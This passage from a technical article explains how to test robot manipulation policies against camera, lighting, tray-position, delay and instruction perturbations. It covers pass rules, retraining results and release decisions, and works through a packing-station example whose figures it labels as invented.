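| Fleet, restricted within a day | 29 | 7 minutes of work |

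For a large fleet with slow repairs, it is worth testing for almost any failure that a person has to clear up. Early deployment is easier to defend if the operator can restrict the robots within a day, as Waymo did after the flood, and if failures have minor consequences. The case for testing first is stronger when tests take less work. In ArmnetBench, resetting and scoring an episode took an operator about ten seconds of active work, by the team's later estimate, although someone also had to watch the robots.

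Many deployments combine the two approaches. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). At the packing station, the team could use the panel to test the conditions it has listed, then have someone watch every episode of a short pilot to look for failures under conditions it hasn't listed. For a condition that occurs in 0.2% of episodes and makes the policy fail 55% of the time, watching about 2,700 episodes, which takes less than six days at 500 cups a day, gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the condition instead lasts a whole day and returns every 500 days, the same pilot has about a 1% chance of including it. A pilot in June also can't test the policy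 in low winter sun, so the designers need to put that condition on the panel.

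## From panel results to repair, restriction or release

When a policy fails a condition, the team can retrain it, keep the robot out of that condition, or accept the failures and supervise the robot. Each response changes a different term in the expected harm from the condition, p(c)·(1 − s(c))·h(c). Retraining raises the success rate s(c). Keeping the robot out of the condition, for example with a stiffer camera mount or a window blind, lowers p(c), the share of episodes in which the condition occurs. Supervision lowers h(c), the average harm per failure, because someone stops the robot before it does more damage.

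Restriction is often the quickest response, and because it doesn't change the policy, the panel's other results stay valid. Majumdar and colleagues describe one form, "targeted deployment", in which a team uses what it knows about where a policy works to choose sites. But some conditions are outside the operator's control, and others depend on someone remembering to act, such as by closing a blind. Supervision can come from a person or from a run-time monitor. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks to catch erratic behaviour, while a vision-language model checks whether the task is progressing. Neither a person nor a monitor is sure to react in time if the arm is about to hit a hand, so that risk needs a guard or a speed limit that works whatever the policy does.

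### A pass rule for each condition

The team should write down what counts as a pass before the first episode. Afterwards, 16 successes out of 20 will look good enough to anyone who wants to ship. Let B be the largest expected harm that the operator accepts from one condition. Solving p(c)·(1 − s(c))·h(c) ≤ B for the success rate gives the requirement, and the condition passes if its lower confidence limit L(c) is at least that high:

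$$L(c)\ \ge\ s_{\min}(c)=\max\left(s_{\text{floor}},\ 1-\frac{B}{p(c)\,h(c)}\right)$$

Without the floor, a rare condition could pass even if the policy always failed in it. That would be a mistake, because a camera that is knocked out of place may stay that way all day.

Suppose the packing station accepts two dropped cups per 1,000 from each condition and sets the floor at 50%. According to its survey (the figures are invented), each level 1 condition affects 1% of cups, each level 2 condition 0.5% and each level 3 condition 0.1%. Each failure counts as one dropped cup, except that failures caused by late commands count double because the gripper tends to close on the rim and break the cup. The operator sets the nominal requirement separately.

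| Condition | Required success rate | Episodes | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 85% | 100 | 8 |
| Level 1 | 80% | 50 | 5 |
| Level 2 | 60% | 20 | 3 |
| Level 3, and all combinations | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| Delay, level 1 | 90% | 50 | 1 |
| Delay, level 2 | 80% | 50 | 5 |

These are one-sided 95% limits, so a condition that falls short of its requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing. If six conditions fall short, the chance that at least one passes can reach 26%. A condition that meets its requirement can also fail. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time passes the ordinary level 1 test 96% of the time, but the stricter test for delay only 28% of the time. Proving a success rate close to the nominal one takes many episodes, and making the condition rarer may take less work.

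Cui and colleagues read tolerances from LIBERO-RIG using either an absolute threshold of 80% success or a relative threshold of 90% of the policy's nominal success rate. The relative threshold is useful for comparing sensitivity but too lenient for release, because a policy like NORA, which succeeds in 83.8% of nominal episodes, would need only a 75% success rate to pass. They apply both thresholds to observed success rates, which works with at least 500 episodes per level. With only 20 episodes, 16 successes give an observed rate of 80% but a lower confidence limit of 60%.

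### What retraining has repaired

Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 new demonstrations, roughly an hour's worth, in each of the three conditions they had predicted would do the most harm: blue light, a blue table and a changed table height. They then trained the policy further on batches with 80% old data and 20% new. Success rose two- to sevenfold in these conditions and two- to fivefold with other colours of light and table, for which they had recorded no new data. Nominal performance also improved.

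A sevenfold rise is possible only from a success rate below 15%, so the ratios look more impressive than the gains in percentage points. The experiment also had no comparison with the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it shows that the new data helped, but not that the predictions picked the best conditions for collecting it.

Liao and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to record demonstrations for retraining. They recorded them either where the policy had failed during testing or where the surrogate model confidently predicted the lowest scores. In the task of standing a cup upright, the mean score before retraining was 0.50 out of 3 at the observed failures and 0.23 at the predicted worst conditions. Yet demonstrations at the observed failures raised the average over all conditions by 0.61 points, while those at the predicted worst conditions raised it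 by only 0.45. Demonstrations at the observed failures also gave the larger gain in the task of putting a green block in a pot.

Both sets of chosen points improved by about the same amount, but demonstrations at the observed failures led to more improvement at the points that nobody had chosen. The very worst points may be hard for the arm, and practice there may teach little that helps elsewhere. This is one experiment with two tasks, so the advantage could be partly luck, but it gives a team no reason to collect all its new data at the panel's lowest-scoring points. A few conditions also got worse after retraining, despite the extra data.

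Training on a wide range of perturbations gives equally uneven results. Fei and colleagues further trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes they had generated with LIBERO-Plus's own perturbation software.

| Changed factor | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% |
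| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 25% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |

The camera problem nearly disappeared, but the arm still failed in more than two thirds of episodes with a changed starting pose. The overall score, which rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, doesn't show this difference.

On LIBERO-RIG, LIBERO-Plus training helped only with changes to the fixed camera. Success rose from 70.1% to 86.7% when that camera was turned and from 59.0% to 78.7% when it was relocated. Even displacing the wrist camera, which the training had not done, caused about as many failures as before. *PerturBot* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three kinds of perturbation training. Each kind mainly improved the corresponding measure of how well the policy used images, language or actions. Task success was 42% without this training, 52% to 56% with one kind and 64% to 68% with two. The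 margins of error are about 14 points, so only the gains from two kinds are convincing.

Retraining can also make a policy worse. In a pilot, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. Camera robustness improved on two groups of short tasks, but nominal success on the Long tasks fell to 69%. When they trained on a second mixture with more long demonstrations, nominal success on the Long tasks recovered to 85%, but most of the camera gains were lost. Neither version beat the original policy overall. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) tries to prevent such forgetting by drawing equally from the original demonstrations and the new corrective data.

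Repairing a policy requires examples of the right movement from the place where it went wrong, so failed episodes are not enough by themselves. *LEAF* (2026) trained π0.5 on successes and failures, each labeled with its outcome. After 30,000 training steps, the policy solved 5 of 62 training scenes by the more lenient of the study's two counts, compared with 14 after training on successes alone.

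Smaller repairs need the same scrutiny. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (2026) rewrote connections to a few nearly inactive neurons to try to correct specific failures. Only one of the four fixes clearly helped: across 200 new scenes, the robot's success rate went up from 56.5% to 70.5%. The other three had almost no effect on what the robot did, or introduced misses of their own.

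### When the panel becomes training data

A panel can guide repair, but a team that trains on the panel's conditions can't then use them to show that the policy is robust. The policy may have learned the panel's particular camera angles, for example, and little else. LIBERO-Plus training removed 84% of camera failures on LIBERO-Plus, but on LIBERO-RIG it removed 56% of failures with a turned camera and 48% of those with a relocated one. The two benchmarks use different severities, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the 84% figure is a poor guide to how the policy will perform under camera changes from outside LIBERO-Plus.

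Repeated testing has a similar effect even if nobody trains on the results. Suppose ten versions of a policy all truly succeed 75% of the time in one condition, and the team tests each 20 times. The best will score about 89% on average, purely by luck. The team should therefore choose a version on one set of episodes and apply the pass rule to new episodes.

Testing a trained factor at new values, such as shifting a tray diagonally when the demonstrations shifted it sideways, shows whether the policy learned more than the examples. To check whether robustness has spread beyond the trained factors, the team needs a held-out factor that they never use for training. Delay is a good choice after visual training because no camera image reveals it directly. In LIBERO-MOR, all seven policies that Chen and colleagues tested kept only 42% to 59% of their nominal success when commands arrived late.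 If a held-out factor reveals a serious weakness, the team has to repair it. If they do so by training, they need to hold out another factor.

A practical panel has a fixed part and a part that the team redraws for every release. The fixed part, with a manifest like LIBERO-RIG's, lets engineers compare two versions of the policy on the same episodes. The redrawn part shows whether the policy has overfit to the fixed part.

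### After release

A new version should run first at one watched station, then at a few, then everywhere, with the old version ready to restore. Every station should log the panel's factors for each episode: the camera angles (from a printed marker in view), the image brightness, the tray's position, the network delay, the last calibration and the exact instruction. It should also log the versions of the policy and the control software. Engineers can then compare each condition's measured frequency with the p(c) in the pass rule. If dim light turns out to affect 3% of cups instead of 1%, the required success rate in dim light rises from 80% to 93%.

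Each escape should become a new condition. Testers first reproduce it on their own arm, then vary it slightly to see how far the weakness extends. *RoboCoEvo* produces training data in a similar way, starting from an observed failure and editing the positions of the robot and objects in a simulator. Such variants can also serve as panel conditions, as long as the team keeps the test variants separate from the training ones.

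The team should rerun the panel after every change to the policy or the hardware, including a new camera, different gripper pads or a different number of actions between images. The pilot by Cui and colleagues shows why retesting only the repaired factor isn't enough. Some companies may want to train continuously on data from working robots, as methods listed in *FailPatch* (2026) already do across robot fleets. A policy trained this way has no stable version to test, so the company would have to freeze one for each release.

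In the *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026), engineers repeatedly sorted failures by frequency, collected data for the common ones and tested again. Success rose from 0% to 75% by the fourth cycle. In that last cycle, success rose from 50% to 75% but average progress through the task rose by less than one point, because the remaining failures came near the end.

### Standards and law

ISO 10218:2025, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on the complete application. It concerns the protection of people, whereas dropped cups are mostly a commercial matter. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that developers mainly apply to driverless vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It sets no pass marks for a policy, but panel results could serve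 as evidence in a safety case, particularly if the team fixed its pass rule in advance.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Machines that reach the EU market before that date must comply with the directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The amendment does not specify a success rate or which perturbations to test. Until harmonised standards exist, manufacturers must still assess risks against current technical standards, and Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to also consider the state of science and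 technology.

Under the new definition, a component intended only for automation performs no safety function, but it is still covered if its failure endangers people. The operator of a policy that packs cups should therefore get legal advice if the arm works beside staff.

### The decisions at the packing station

The station's team tests Policy A. The first run has 820 episodes: 100 nominal, 350 at level 1, 170 at level 2, 140 at level 3 and 60 with all seven factors changed. At one minute per episode, it takes about 14 hours. The policy packs 95 of 100 cups in the nominal condition. The table gives invented successes at levels 1, 2 and 3, and a cross marks each condition that misses its requirement.

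| Factor and levels | First run | After changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera turned 2°, 5°, 10° | 47, 15 ✗, 10 ✗ | 47, –, – | Restrict: fit a stiffer mount; the robot stops if the turn exceeds 2° |
| Wrist camera turned 2°, 4°, 8° | 46, 17, 12 ✗ | 46, 17, – | Restrict: fit a pin that holds the mount within 4° |
| Light at 80%, 60%, 40% | 48, 19, 16 | 48, 18, 16 | Release |
| Tray shifted 2, 4, 8 cm | 43 ✗, 12 ✗, 5 ✗ | 48, 19, 17 | Retrain, then release |
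| Commands delayed 50, 150, 250 ms | 48 ✗, 47, 18 | 48, 46, 18 | Restrict: give the policy its own server |
| Commands rotated 2°, 5°, 10° | 46, 18, 13 ✗ | 47, 17, – | Restrict: check calibration after every repair and stop above 5° |
| Synonym, added remark, typing errors | 47, 19, 18 | 46, 16 ✗, 17 | Restrict: replace typing with a button |
| All seven at levels 1, 2, 3 | 12 ✗, 4 ✗, 0 ✗ | 18, 15, 9 ✗ | Release levels 1 and 2; supervise level 3 |

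The team retrains the policy only for the tray, because staff will keep sliding trays in by hand. They record about 100 demonstrations with the tray in many positions and mix them with the old data. They also install the new mount, pin, server and calibration check. The second run leaves out the four conditions that these measures prevent and uses new tray positions. The combined conditions now stay within the new limits for the cameras and the calibration. This run takes 740 episodes, which brings the total to 1,560 episodes, or 26 hours. The demonstrations take about another hour and a half.

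With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the policy packs 48 of 50 cups in both runs, but only the second result passes. The new server has halved the share of cups that this delay affects, which lowers the requirement from 90% to 80%. The team changed the station and measured p(c) again, but didn't relax the rule after seeing the result.

With an irrelevant remark in the instruction, successes fall from 19 to 16. Retraining may have caused this, but a policy with a true success rate of 90% would succeed 16 times or fewer 13% of the time by chance. The team doesn't need to find out which explanation is right, because a button that always sends the same tested sentence keeps irrelevant remarks out of the instruction.

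The strongest combination of perturbations still causes failures in 11 of 20 episodes. This combination is rare, and no single measure would prevent the failures, so the operator accepts them with supervision. A scale under the carton counts the packed cups, and the robot stops and calls someone after three failures in a row. Under the strongest combination, it stops after an average of about 11 attempts and six lost cups. Under nominal conditions, a false alarm occurs about once every 17 days.

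The station then packs 1,000 cups while someone watches. If every condition barely met its requirement and the nominal failure rate stayed at 5%, about 74 cups would fail. More than about 90 failures would suggest that something is missing from the panel, and the team would look for it in the log before opening a second station.
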